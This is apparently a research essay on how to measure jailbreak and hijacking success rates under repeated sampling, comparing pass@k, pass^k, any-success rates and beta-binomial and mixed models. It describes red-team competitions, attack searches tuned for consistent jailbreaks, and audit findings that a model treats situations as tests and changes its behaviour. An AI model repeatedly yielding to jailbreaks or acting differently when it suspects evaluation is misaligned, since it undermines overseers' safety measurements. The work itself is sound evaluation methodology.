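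*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) proposes a different stopping rule, sampling each prompt until its estimated failure rate settles, and reports that this usually takes about 20 to 50 responses. The rule suits the mean rate better than the any-success rate. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of giving 50 safe responses in a row, and its estimated rate would then appear to have settled at zero. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three responses per prompt for benchmarks and at least ten for deployment decisions, but a prompt that fails 1% of the time would pass a ten-response test about 90% of the time.

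The any-success rate is also hard to interpret if some prompts get more responses than others. Suppose timeouts leave a random half of A's prompts with only five responses. The any-success rate would then average 17.5%, between the 15% expected from five responses per prompt and the 20% expected from ten. Evaluators can fix this by scoring every prompt on the same number of responses, preferably by averaging over all the ways to choose them, as the standard pass@k estimator does.

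The problem is harder to fix when evaluators sample more responses to suspicious prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which prompts with five safe responses would fail in further testing. For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts they ranked as riskiest (41%) failed at least once in 150 responses, compared with 16% of all prompts with five safe responses. This is a good way to find failures that a developer can fix. But adding those 201 prompts to the original 771 gives 17.1% of the benchmark, which doesn't estimate the any-success rate at either 5 or 150 responses.

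### Rare lapses and constant ones

With enough attempts, the any-success rate can approach 100% even for models that fail at very different rates. If one model fails 1% of the time on every prompt and another fails half the time, their any-success rates after 500 attempts are 99.3% and practically 100%. Nguyen and colleagues reached exactly 100% for Llama 2 after 100 attempts per request when they counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Some of those responses were incoherent, so the judge's false positives contributed to the result.

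The same thing can happen when a whole model is counted as failed after one successful attack. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. This shows that all 13 were vulnerable, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

The any-success rate counts a prompt that fails once the same as one that fails every time, even when the rate is well below 100%. Ten of A's prompts failed once in ten tries and four failed every time, yet each of these prompts adds one percentage point to A's rate. B's rate is higher than A's even though none of B's prompts failed every time. A successful attack can also be hard to repeat. When Hughes and colleagues sent prompts that had already worked again, only about 20% of the new responses were harmful.

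Supporters of the any-success rate can reply that an attacker who gets an answer once doesn't need to get it again. This is convincing if one answer is enough to cause the harm, but some projects would take many. Anthropic's description of its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards says the company is most concerned about jailbreaks that extract detailed, accurate information for most of the questions in a domain. Someone with twenty questions would need twenty attempts if the model always complied, but about 200 if it complied one time in ten. More attempts also give the developer more chances to notice, and Anthropic runs classifiers that look for attempted jailbreaks.

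Prompts that pass may also have widely different failure rates, since after ten safe responses the 95% upper bound on a prompt's failure rate is still 26%. The evaluators chose to collect ten responses, but a real attacker might stop after three attempts or make many more than ten.

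## The case for pass@k at several numbers of attempts

The mean rate and the any-success rate, which ranked models A and B in opposite orders, are the two ends of the pass@k curve. Pass@k equals the mean rate when k = 1, and its standard estimate equals the any-success rate when k = n, the number of responses sampled per prompt. Evaluators with ten responses per prompt can also estimate the points in between, such as the chance of at least one unsafe response in three or five attempts.

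The argument for reporting pass@k at several values of k is that readers can choose the number of attempts relevant to them, so evaluators needn't choose one for everyone. A company that runs a chatbot for ordinary customers can read the curve at k = 1. If it worries about people who press "regenerate" a few times without rephrasing, it can look at k = 5, and a security team that expects a script to retry all night will want the largest k available. The curve also removes the main defect of the any-success rate, which depends on how many responses the evaluators collected. A laboratory with ten responses per prompt and another with fifty can both estimate pass@5, and their estimates have the same expected value if they test the same model in the same way.

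Model A's pass@k rises from 8.0% at one attempt to 10.7% at two, 15.0% at five and 20.0% at ten. The invented model with a rate of 8% on every prompt also starts at 8.0% but rises to 15.4%, 34.1% and 56.6%, so two or three more points on the curve are enough to tell the models apart. The rise from k to k + 1 is the chance that the first unsafe response comes exactly on attempt k + 1. If the curve soon flattens, most prompts either get an unsafe response in the first few attempts or keep getting safe ones.

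Milletarì and Kundu show what testing at several numbers of attempts can reveal. They compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks, counting a completed task as a success. At one attempt, the trained model was better in all five business areas, by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points. At five attempts the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at twenty it had almost vanished. Training had mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes do. Similarly, a safety update could halve the mean rate of unsafe responses by making them rarer on the prompts that already cause them, yet leave nearly as many prompts that work for an attacker who keeps trying.

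### From working programs to unsafe answers

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, made pass@k a standard measure. A program "passes" if it gets through a set of automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem when only one had to pass. Three of the problems show why the second figure is so much higher. Codex's chance of solving them with a single sample was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The third problem adds almost nothing to the score at k = 1, but with 100 samples the chance of at least one correct program is 39%.

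The formula also applies to safety tests, where a "pass" is an unsafe response, but two of its assumptions need to be rechecked.

Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the score of someone who can use an oracle, in their case the tests, to pick the best of k samples. A version of Codex with further training produced at least one correct program in 100 samples for 77.5% of problems, but it solved only 44.5% when the sample was chosen without the tests, by taking the one the model gave the highest average probability. An attacker who wants an insulting poem can see at once whether an attempt worked, but one who wants a synthesis route and lacks the chemistry to check it may receive ten confident answers and not know which is right. For requests like the second, pass@k overstates how much repeated attempts help a novice, unless the novice could apply the judge's criteria.

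The other condition concerns the sampling settings. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one mid-sized model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied samples help when only one has to succeed. An attacker who controls the temperature can make the same adjustment. A curve measured at a single temperature therefore describes only attackers who can't change it, and at large k it may underestimate the success rate of those who can.

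### Counting subsets

The simplest way to measure pass@5 is to sample five responses per prompt and count the prompts with at least one unsafe response. Chen and colleagues note that this estimate can have high variance, since each prompt contributes only a yes or no. They instead sampled 200 programs per problem and estimated pass@k for k up to 100.

Their estimator treats the n responses as a stock of possible smaller experiments. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k of the n responses. If c of the n are unsafe, then n − c are safe, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of the possible choices contain only safe responses. The share of choices with at least one unsafe response is therefore

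$$h_k(c)=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where the fraction is zero if fewer than k responses are safe. The pass@k estimate for the whole test is the average of $h_k(c)$ over prompts.

For each of the six prompts on which model A gave five unsafe responses out of ten, the responses form 45 possible pairs. Ten of these pairs contain only safe responses and the other 35 contain at least one unsafe response, so the estimate for two attempts is 35/45, or 77.8%. For a prompt with one unsafe response in ten, the estimate for k attempts is k/10, because that response is in one tenth of the possible sets of one, half of the sets of five, and the only set of ten.

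The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals the true value. Any k responses picked from the row without looking at their labels are k independent attempts, so the chance that all of them are safe is $(1-p)^k$. Different choices of k responses overlap, so they aren't independent of one another, but this doesn't change the expected value of their average.

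With 200 samples the binomial coefficients become enormous ($\binom{200}{100}$ has 59 digits), and Chen and colleagues recommend computing the fraction as a product instead:

$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}=\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{n-c-j}{n-j}.$$

Each factor is the chance that the next response drawn is safe, given that all the earlier ones were. For two attempts on a prompt with five unsafe responses out of ten, the product is 5/10 × 4/9, or 2/9, so the chance of drawing at least one unsafe response is again 77.8%.

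### Why the shortcut comes out too low

Chen and colleagues warn that estimating p by c/n and putting the result into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a biased estimate. On A's prompts with five unsafe responses, this method gives 75% for two attempts, below the 77.8% from counting pairs.

The shortcut amounts to drawing from the row's ten responses with replacement, so the same safe response can be drawn twice, and the second draw then adds nothing. A real second attempt always produces a new response. The shortcut therefore underestimates the chance of success whenever k is above 1 and the row contains both safe and unsafe responses.

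The gap can be large when k is close to n. For a prompt with p = 0.1, the true chance of an unsafe response in five attempts is 41.0%. If evaluators collect ten responses and use the shortcut, their estimates average 34.9%. For ten attempts, the true chance is 65.1% and the shortcut estimates average 49.4%.

Putting the mean rate of the whole test into the formula made model A's result too high. This is a different mistake from the shortcut, which handles each prompt separately and makes the result too low.

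On a single prompt, the shortcut can be more accurate than the unbiased estimator because its estimates vary less. With p = 0.1, ten responses and k = 5, its typical error (the root of the average squared error) is 29 percentage points, against 33 for the unbiased estimator. However, an evaluation averages over many prompts, which largely cancels the random errors but not the bias. Across 100 prompts like this one, the typical error is 6.7 points for the shortcut and 3.3 for the unbiased estimator. The shortcut's smaller standard error doesn't make it more accurate here. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the standard error of a biased estimator measures its spread around its own average, which may be far from the truth.

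For model A, the figures are:

| Attempts k | Pass@k, unbiased | Standard error across prompts (points) | Pass@k by the shortcut | Pass^k, unbiased |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8.0% | 2.2 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 2.6 | 10.4% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 3.2 | 13.9% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 4.0 | 16.5% | 4.0% |

### Uncertainty on one prompt

If the evaluators sent one prompt another ten times, c would probably change, and so would the estimate. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of the estimate for a prompt with rate p:

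$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(h_k(c)\bigr)=\sum_{c=0}^{n}h_k(c)^2\binom{n}{c}p^c(1-p)^{n-c}-\bigl(1-(1-p)^k\bigr)^2 .$$

The sum adds up the squared estimate for every possible count, weighted by the probability of that count. Subtracting the square of the true value gives the variance. With p = 0.1 and k = 5, the standard error is 49 percentage points for five responses, 33 for ten and 23 for twenty. So a pass@5 figure for a single prompt is very rough at the sample sizes that safety tests commonly use.

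Since p is unknown, Milletarì and Kundu replace it with c/n, and they warn about the extreme cases. If none of the ten responses is unsafe, the estimate of p is zero, so every term in the formula is zero and so is the estimated standard error. The estimated standard error is also zero if all ten are unsafe. On model A, this affects 84 of the 100 prompts.

That zero is misleading, because the 95% upper bound on p after ten safe responses is 26%. A prompt with that rate would produce at least one unsafe response in five attempts 78% of the time, and in ten attempts 95% of the time. After any number n of safe responses to a prompt, the upper bound on its pass@n is also 95%, because the bound on p is defined as the rate at which n safe responses in a row have a 5% chance.

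An estimate of zero for such a prompt can be wrong without biasing the average. If many prompts have p = 0.1, about 35% of them will produce no unsafe response in ten samples and receive an estimate of zero at k = 10. The other 65% will receive an estimate of 100%. All of these estimates are wrong, but they average about 65%, which is the true value for each prompt. Pass@k is therefore more reliable as a summary of a whole test than as a label on individual prompts.

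### Uncertainty over the set of prompts

For a claim about new prompts of the same kind, the evaluators need the spread between prompts. Miller's procedure for the mean rate works here if the estimates $h_k(c)$ replace the shares c/n in the formula. At k = 5, model A's estimates are 0 for 80 prompts, 0.5 for ten, 0.996 for six and 1 for four. The mean is 15.0% with a standard error of 3.2 points, which gives a 95% interval from 8.7% to 21.3%. The log-odds version, which suits lopsided data better, runs from just under 10% to a little over 22%.

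This standard error already includes the noise within prompts, because chance variation in the counts adds to the spread of the estimates. Adding the one-prompt variances would count that noise twice. The one-prompt variances are useful on their own when the question is about the same 100 prompts. For model A's average at k = 5, with c/n in place of p, they give a standard error of about one point. This is too small, because 84 prompts contribute nothing to it.

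Intervals at different values of k come from the same responses, so they tend to be wrong together. If A's evaluators happened to pick too many of the prompts that always fail, every point on the curve is too high. Four intervals that all exclude some value are therefore not four independent pieces of evidence against it.

### As k approaches n

As k approaches n, there are fewer distinct sets of k responses to average over. With ten responses, there are 252 ways to choose five, ten ways to choose nine, and one way to choose ten. At k = 10, each prompt's estimate is 1 if any response was unsafe and 0 otherwise. For a prompt with p = 0.1, the standard error of the estimate is 9 percentage points at k = 1, 33 at k = 5, and 48 at k = 10.

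Model A gave exactly one unsafe response on each of ten prompts. Together, these prompts contribute one percentage point to the total at k = 1, five at k = 5 and ten at k = 10, so half of the final figure comes from ten single responses. The standard error for the whole test grows less, from 2.2 to 4.0 points, because averaging over 100 prompts averages out much of the noise. At k = n, the evaluators can also switch to the Wilson interval, as they can for any other any-success rate.

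Where practical, a sensible rule is to sample about twice as many responses as the largest k, as Chen and colleagues did. An evaluator with ten responses would then publish the curve up to k = 5 and mark anything beyond that as rough. When k exceeds the number of responses, there are no subsets of size k to count, so estimating pass@k requires assumptions about the prompts.

Evaluators can also choose k to get the result they want. Someone who wants a model to look safe can report only k = 1, and someone selling a defence can report the k at which it helps most. The choice can even change whether A or B looks safer, because their curves cross between three and four attempts. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by fixing the values of k before seeing the results and publishing the results for every value.

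### When an attack has to work every time

The unbiased estimator of pass^k, the chance that all k attempts produce an unsafe response, comes from the same kind of counting. Of the $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k responses, $\binom{c}{k}$ contain only unsafe ones, so the estimate for a prompt is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

The shortcut $(c/n)^k$ overestimates the probability that all k responses are unsafe, because drawing with replacement can count the same unsafe response more than once. The corresponding shortcut for pass@k gives an underestimate. Milletarì and Kundu note that replacing p by 1 − p turns the variance of one measure into the variance of the other.

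Model A's pass^k falls from 8.0% at k = 1 to 5.3% at k = 2 and 4.0% at k = 5, then stays there. The remaining 4.0% comes from the four prompts that failed on all ten attempts. At k = 10, the Wilson interval for pass^k is 1.6% to 9.8%.

As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of prompts that can ever fail, and pass^k approaches the share that always fail. Published results show that the two can differ widely even at ordinary values of k. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models twenty times on each of 507 business tasks, the same tasks that Milletarì and Kundu used. In both studies, success means completing the task correctly.

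| Model and test | k | One attempt | At least one success in k | All k succeed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound on an agent's performance and pass^k a pessimistic one. These labels are reversed in a safety test, and "bound" is too strong a word in either setting because both figures keep changing as k increases. Pass^k can also add a lot to a comparison. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by 9 points at one attempt and by 30 points on the share of tasks that succeeded on all twenty attempts.

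Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, apply the all-or-nothing standard to jailbreaks, proposing that a prompt count as a successful attack only if all k verdicts on it are "harmful". They argue that a jailbreak with an excellent published success rate may work only half the time in use. They tested four automated attacks on five open-weight models, with two versions of Meta's Llama Guard as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations they plotted. The best-performing attack fell from 96% to 80%, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

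Those drops are real, but most readers would misinterpret them. In this part of the study, k counts repeated calls to the judge. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same response, every curve became flat, and they concluded that the judge's randomness caused the whole decline. One attack's rate at ten verdicts was 86% at a judge temperature of zero and 32% at a temperature of 1. The experiment shows that a randomly sampled judge often contradicts itself. It doesn't measure how often a model that has given in to an attack once will do so again, which is what pass^k would measure in a table with one verdict per response.

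The decline also doesn't show, contrary to the paper's argument, that the rate from one verdict was inflated. If a judge recognises a harmful response 95% of the time, ten independent verdicts will all label it harmful only about 60% of the time. Requiring all ten verdicts to agree removes false alarms but also discards many correct verdicts. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes the disagreement at no extra cost, although the judge can still make the same mistake every time.

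The size of the drops is also less certain than it looks. Monteuuis and colleagues put Wilson intervals around their rates, treating each prompt-seed pair as a separate observation, but five runs on one prompt aren't equivalent to five independent prompts. Their appendix describes 1,000 prompts, yet they attribute some of the variation between seeds to a ten-prompt evaluation set, where one changed result moves the rate by ten percentage points.

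Another experiment in the paper addresses reliability more directly. Its search for a jailbreak accepted a candidate only after it had succeeded ten times in a row, instead of once. The share of prompts that later passed all ten verdicts rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. Attackers can apparently get more consistent jailbreaks by requiring consistency during the search, at least against these models, which have fairly limited safety training.

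The case for pass^k is strongest when an attacker needs the jailbreak to keep working, for example to sell it to others or to ask a long list of questions. Developers can also use the figure, because a failure that occurs on every attempt is easy to reproduce and gives engineers a clear test of whether a fix has worked.

Pass^k can be badly misleading as a headline measure of safety, though. If a model gives an unsafe response half the time on every prompt, its pass^10 is 0.1% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. The pass^10 suggests near-perfect safety, but anyone who wants a single unsafe answer will need only about two attempts on average. A defence that merely made the model unpredictable would lower pass^k and help almost nobody. Defenders concerned about a single disclosure should therefore report pass@k, and add pass^k for readers who want to know how reliably the attacks work.

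### What developers publish

Some system cards already contain points from a pass@k curve. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down attack success by environment, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. In hijacking attacks on the graphical interface, the safeguards reduced the success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the rate stayed at 0% through 200 attempts.

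The breakdown by attempts matters because success rates at two points, such as 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% at 200 without safeguards, don't determine the rates in between. Two examples, both assuming independent attempts, fit these published figures. If about 17% of the attacks always worked and the rest succeeded once in 150 tries, the rate at ten attempts would be 23%. If 79% of the attacks worked a little more than one time in five and the others never did, the rate at ten attempts would be 73%. With a third figure at ten attempts, a customer could tell which of these very different products they were buying.

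Other results in Anthropic's cards are closer to mean rates. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the Claude Mythos 5.2 card's rule for its behavioural audit, which is to report the share of transcripts that score 6 or higher on a ten-point scale. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high on whether the model treats the situation as a test and lets this affect what it does, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Such a share gives pass@k only at k = 1.

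Rankings are even less informative. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a benchmark for hijacking attacks made by the security company Gray Swan. How much such a lead matters depends on k, because a model can be the best at one attempt and lose its advantage by the hundredth.

Readers also need to know which product a rate describes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which allow the company to offer it to everyone. A pass@k curve for Mythos in those areas could be far too high for Fable, and the size of the gap may differ between k = 1 and k = 100.

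Monteuuis and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an attack success rate should state the number of successes required during the search, the number of verdicts required afterwards, and the judge's temperature. A developer could also report n, an interval at each k, and the number of prompts. The most useful addition would be the number of prompts at each value of c, because readers could then calculate pass@k, pass^k and their standard errors across prompts for every k up to n.

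## The case for modelling how prompts differ

Every rate described so far depends on one thing, the way per-prompt rates are distributed. If p is the rate of a prompt picked at random and E stands for the average over prompts, then

$$\text{mean rate}=E[p],\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-E[(1-p)^k],\qquad \text{pass}^k=E[p^k],$$

and the any-success rate over n responses estimates pass@n. Advocates of statistical modelling conclude that evaluators should estimate the distribution first and derive the rates and their intervals from it. The choice of headline figure then matters less, because a single fit yields all of them.

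The observed shares c/n are a poor substitute for the distribution of rates across prompts. If every prompt had a rate of exactly 8% and were sampled ten times, 43% of prompts would have no unsafe response and 19% would have two or more. A chart of the shares would make the prompts appear to differ when they don't. Milletarì and Kundu point to this chance variation in observed shares, and removing it requires an assumption about how prompts differ.

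### The beta-binomial model

The most common assumption is that per-prompt rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$ and its average is α/(α+β). When α and β are both large, the prompts have similar rates. When both are well below 1, most prompts have rates close to 0 or 1.

The model generates the table of labels in two steps. Each prompt draws its rate p from the Beta distribution, and its n responses are then tosses of a coin with that rate. Nobody observes p, so the evaluator averages over its possible values. As Feng and colleagues set out for jailbreaks, the probability of c unsafe responses is

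$$P(c)=\binom{n}{c}\frac{B(c+\alpha,\;n-c+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where B is the beta function, available in any statistics package. The evaluator calculates this probability for every prompt's count, multiplies the results together and finds the α and β that make the product largest. The product is called the marginal likelihood.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, give the formulas that turn the fitted values into rates:

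$$\text{pass@}k=1-\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i},\qquad \text{pass}^k=\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\alpha+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}.$$

They also derive standard errors from how steeply the likelihood falls from its peak. The formulas allow k to exceed n, which is why forecasters like this model.

For model A, the best fit is roughly α = 0.055 and β = 0.535. It implies a mean rate of 9.3% (standard error 2.3 points) and a pass@10 of 19.6% (standard error 3.9 points). Direct calculation gave a mean rate of 8.0% (standard error 2.2 points) and a pass@10 of 20.0% (standard error 4.0 points). So when every row of the table has ten responses, fitting the distribution adds almost no precision and raises the estimated mean rate by 1.3 points.

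The model is more useful when the number of responses varies between prompts. It handles this variation because each count enters the likelihood with its own n. Stopping at the first unsafe response biases c/n, but it doesn't cause a problem for the model. As long as the stopping rule uses only the recorded labels, the likelihood for a prompt depends only on its numbers of safe and unsafe responses. The model is reliable in these cases only if the Beta assumption is roughly right.

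### Partial pooling

The fitted distribution also improves the estimates for single prompts. Suppose earlier tests of many similar prompts suggest that rates follow Beta(0.4, 4), which has an average of 9.1%. In Bayesian terms this is the prior, the distribution the evaluator assumes before seeing a prompt's responses. After c unsafe responses in n, the updated distribution (the posterior) is Beta(α + c, β + n − c), and its average is

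$$\frac{\alpha+c}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

A prompt with no unsafe response in ten therefore gets an estimated rate of 0.4/14.4, or 2.8%, instead of zero. The estimate is a weighted average of the prompt's own share of unsafe responses, with a weight of 10/14.4, and the prior average of 9.1%, with a weight of 4.4/14.4. Statisticians call this partial pooling because each prompt's estimate also uses data from the other prompts. The more responses a prompt has, the less its estimate depends on the others.

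| Unsafe responses out of 10 | Observed share | Estimate with Beta(0.4, 4) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 72.2% |

Pooling also narrows the uncertainty. Ten safe responses alone leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on a prompt's rate of unsafe responses, and this prior lowers the bound to 11%. A row where sampling stopped because the first response was unsafe has an observed unsafe share of 100%, but its estimated rate with this prior is 1.4/5.4, or 26%.

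The last line of the table should worry a safety team, because four of A's prompts failed on every attempt and the model estimates their failure rate at only 72%. Under Beta(0.4, 4), fewer than one prompt in 10,000 has a failure rate above 90%, so the model attributes ten failures out of ten largely to chance. The accuracy of pooling depends on the distribution used. The distribution fitted to A's own data, which allows for prompts that nearly always fail, gives an estimate of 95% for the same four.

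### Mixed models and the typical prompt

A logistic mixed model describes the differences on the log-odds scale instead. It assumes

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\mu+b_i,$$

where the intercept μ is the same for all prompts and $b_i$, the random effect of prompt i, comes from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The evaluator can add terms for anything else that varies, such as the language of the prompt or the person who judged the response.

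Researchers already use this model on safety data. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt a random intercept because the same prompts recur across runs and conditions, such as with and without web search. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in several languages, adds a random intercept for each rater, so that a strict rater doesn't make a prompt look more dangerous than it is.

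Readers can easily misinterpret the intercept. Converting μ back into a probability gives the rate of the middle prompt, the one with $b_i = 0$. When most rates are low, the mean rate is higher because a few prompts with high rates pull it up. With μ = −4 and σ = 2, the middle prompt has a rate of 1.8% and the mean rate is 6.8%. Calculating the mean rate requires converting the log-odds of every possible prompt into a probability and then averaging. Pass@k also has to be calculated for each possible prompt before averaging.

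In these models, a change can also affect the middle prompt's rate differently from the mean rate. Suppose a safety update lowers every prompt's log-odds by 1, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by 0.37. The middle prompt's rate falls by 63%, to 0.7%, but the mean rate falls by only about half, to 3.2%. Working in the other direction, from averages to underlying quality, Li and Ding (2026) show in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* that plain averages of judges' scores can lead to wrong conclusions about differences in quality between groups, because scores don't rise in a straight line with quality.

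### Tests on ability benchmarks

The most official endorsement of mixed models comes from NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026). It compares three ways of calculating accuracy and its interval, using simulated data and the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. Two need no statistical model of the questions. One is the usual average with a standard error based on the spread of the question scores, and the other uses repeated trials on each question. The third is a generalized linear mixed model, the family that includes the logistic version.

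The best method depended on the target. For accuracy on the fixed list of questions, NIST reports that the usual average gave intervals much wider than necessary, and that the repeated-trials method corrected this without a mixed model. For accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, the usual intervals were valid, but repeated trials made them narrower, and the mixed model made them narrower still. The accuracy estimates barely differed between methods. NIST's result depends on the model being "well specified", meaning that its assumptions about how questions differ fit the data.

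The mixed model also provided information that an average can't. The tested models scored about 83% on each of two tasks, reading small tables and spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, their results tended to be consistent across attempts at the same question and varied more between questions. On the argument task, they were less consistent across attempts at the same question. In a safety test, the first pattern would point to particular prompts that need fixing, and the second to general unreliability.

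NIST's three benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, where models get many questions right and many wrong. A safety table with 80 of its 100 rows empty gives a mixed model much less information, so the gain in precision seen on those benchmarks may not apply to it.

The UK AI Security Institute has built software for such models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, demonstrate it on three cases, two of which concern rates for a single AI model. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the software estimated its accuracy at 47% and 84% respectively. Averaging all the answers would give about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model, which treats the two domains as draws from a common distribution, estimated overall accuracy midway between the two domains' accuracies. Luettgau and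 colleagues concede that averaging within each domain first might give the same result, but doubt it would give a reliable standard error.

The other case is closer to repeated safety testing. Four AI models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for agents, about ten times per task at various levels of reasoning effort, giving 11,650 results. On most tasks they either always succeeded or always failed. Luettgau and colleagues found that a beta-binomial model scored better than a plain binomial one on an estimate of how well each would predict new data. Both included an effect for each task, but the binomial model added it to the effects of the AI model, difficulty level and reasoning effort, while the beta-binomial model let each combination have its own rate. Agent tests and jailbreak tests share this all-or-nothing pattern, so evaluators modelling safety data would do better to start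 from the beta-binomial.

### A prior for every question

Bayesian methods can estimate each question's success rate separately, without pooling across questions. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with an estimate that gives each question its own uniform prior, under which all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely. When responses are graded yes or no, this amounts to adding one success and one failure to each question's results and then averaging. The method ranks models in the same order as the plain average and gives a standard error by formula, without resampling. It also extends to judges who use more than two grades.

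To test their method, Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 answers per question on four mathematics competitions and counted how many it took for the ranking of eleven models to reach its final order. On one competition, their method took about 44 answers per question on average, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. On another, the figures were 27 and 49. On a third, neither method's ranking settled within 80 answers.

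These results show that the average is less noisy than pass@k, but they don't show that it should replace pass@k in a safety test. The "final order" ranked models by their average score over all 80 answers, so pass@k counted as wrong whenever it ranked models differently from the average. By that standard, pass@10 is wrong when it ranks A as safer than B, even though that difference is real and matters to anyone worried about persistent attackers.

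The uniform prior causes a more serious problem when rates are low. It in effect adds one safe and one unsafe response to each of A's rows, so the estimated rate is 180 out of 1,200, or 15.0%, with a 95% interval from 13.3% to 16.7%. Two extra responses hardly matter when each prompt has 80, but they nearly double A's rate when each has ten. A model with no unsafe response in 1,000 would get an estimate of 8.3%. This happens because independent uniform priors on 100 prompts together imply near certainty that the mean rate is about one half, even though each prior expresses ignorance about its own prompt.

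Hariri and colleagues' estimate can be converted exactly into the plain average, which fixes the problem. After the conversion, A's rate is 8.0% with a standard error of 1.0 point, which is sensible for the same 100 prompts. Evaluators who use the method on safety data should publish the converted estimate.

### How much the prior matters

Critics of Bayesian methods usually object to the prior's influence, and A's 15% shows that this objection can be justified even when the prior looks neutral. The example from *HiBayES* has a similar weakness. Its prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, but the two domains differed by about 1.8. The data set had thousands of answers, enough to outweigh the prior. With ten answers per domain, the prior would have made the two estimates almost equal. This is a concern because Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework especially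 for small data sets.

They reply that readers can criticise a stated prior, unlike the hidden assumptions of simpler methods, and they advise evaluators to simulate data from the prior and check that the results look plausible. That check would have caught both problems. An evaluator who simulated tables from 100 independent uniform priors would find a mean rate near 50% every time, which is implausible for a modern chat model.

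The prior also has much less influence when it is placed on the distribution's settings rather than on each prompt. Bowyer and colleagues do this in the clustered model that kept its coverage in small samples. They draw thousands of pairs of values, one for the overall rate and one for the similarity within clusters, and weight each pair by how well it predicts the observed counts. The resulting interval reflects the uncertainty about α and β, which a single best fit ignores. The uniform prior applies only once, to the overall rate, so its influence can't accumulate over 100 prompts.

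For a safety test after an update, it seems a bad idea to base the prior on results from the previous version of the same model, because the test is meant to find out whether the update broke something and such a prior builds in the assumption that it probably didn't. Hariri and colleagues tried this kind of prior with simulated models, adding up to 16 old results per question to the new ones. The old results improved the ranking while new ones were scarce, but adding larger numbers of them made the ranking worse once more new results had come in.

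### When the shape is wrong

Even with plenty of prompts, the Beta distribution may not resemble the real one. Evaluators can check by comparing the number of prompts at each count with the number the fitted model expects. For A, the comparison goes badly:

| Unsafe responses out of 10 | Prompts observed | Prompts expected |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80 | 80.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 2 to 4 | 0 | 5.9 |
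| 5 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 6 to 9 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.5 |

The model fits the empty rows but almost none of the others, which explains why its mean rate was off. A's invented counts are more clustered than real ones would be, but a single Beta distribution can fit real data poorly too. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, had to add a separate group of prompts that never fail.

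Mixtures of distributions are a general way to model how prompts differ. Tironi and colleagues combine up to four Beta distributions and choose the number using a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. They tested this on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 trials per question. A single Beta scored best in 95% of the fits, but they acknowledge that another criterion might suit the purpose better.

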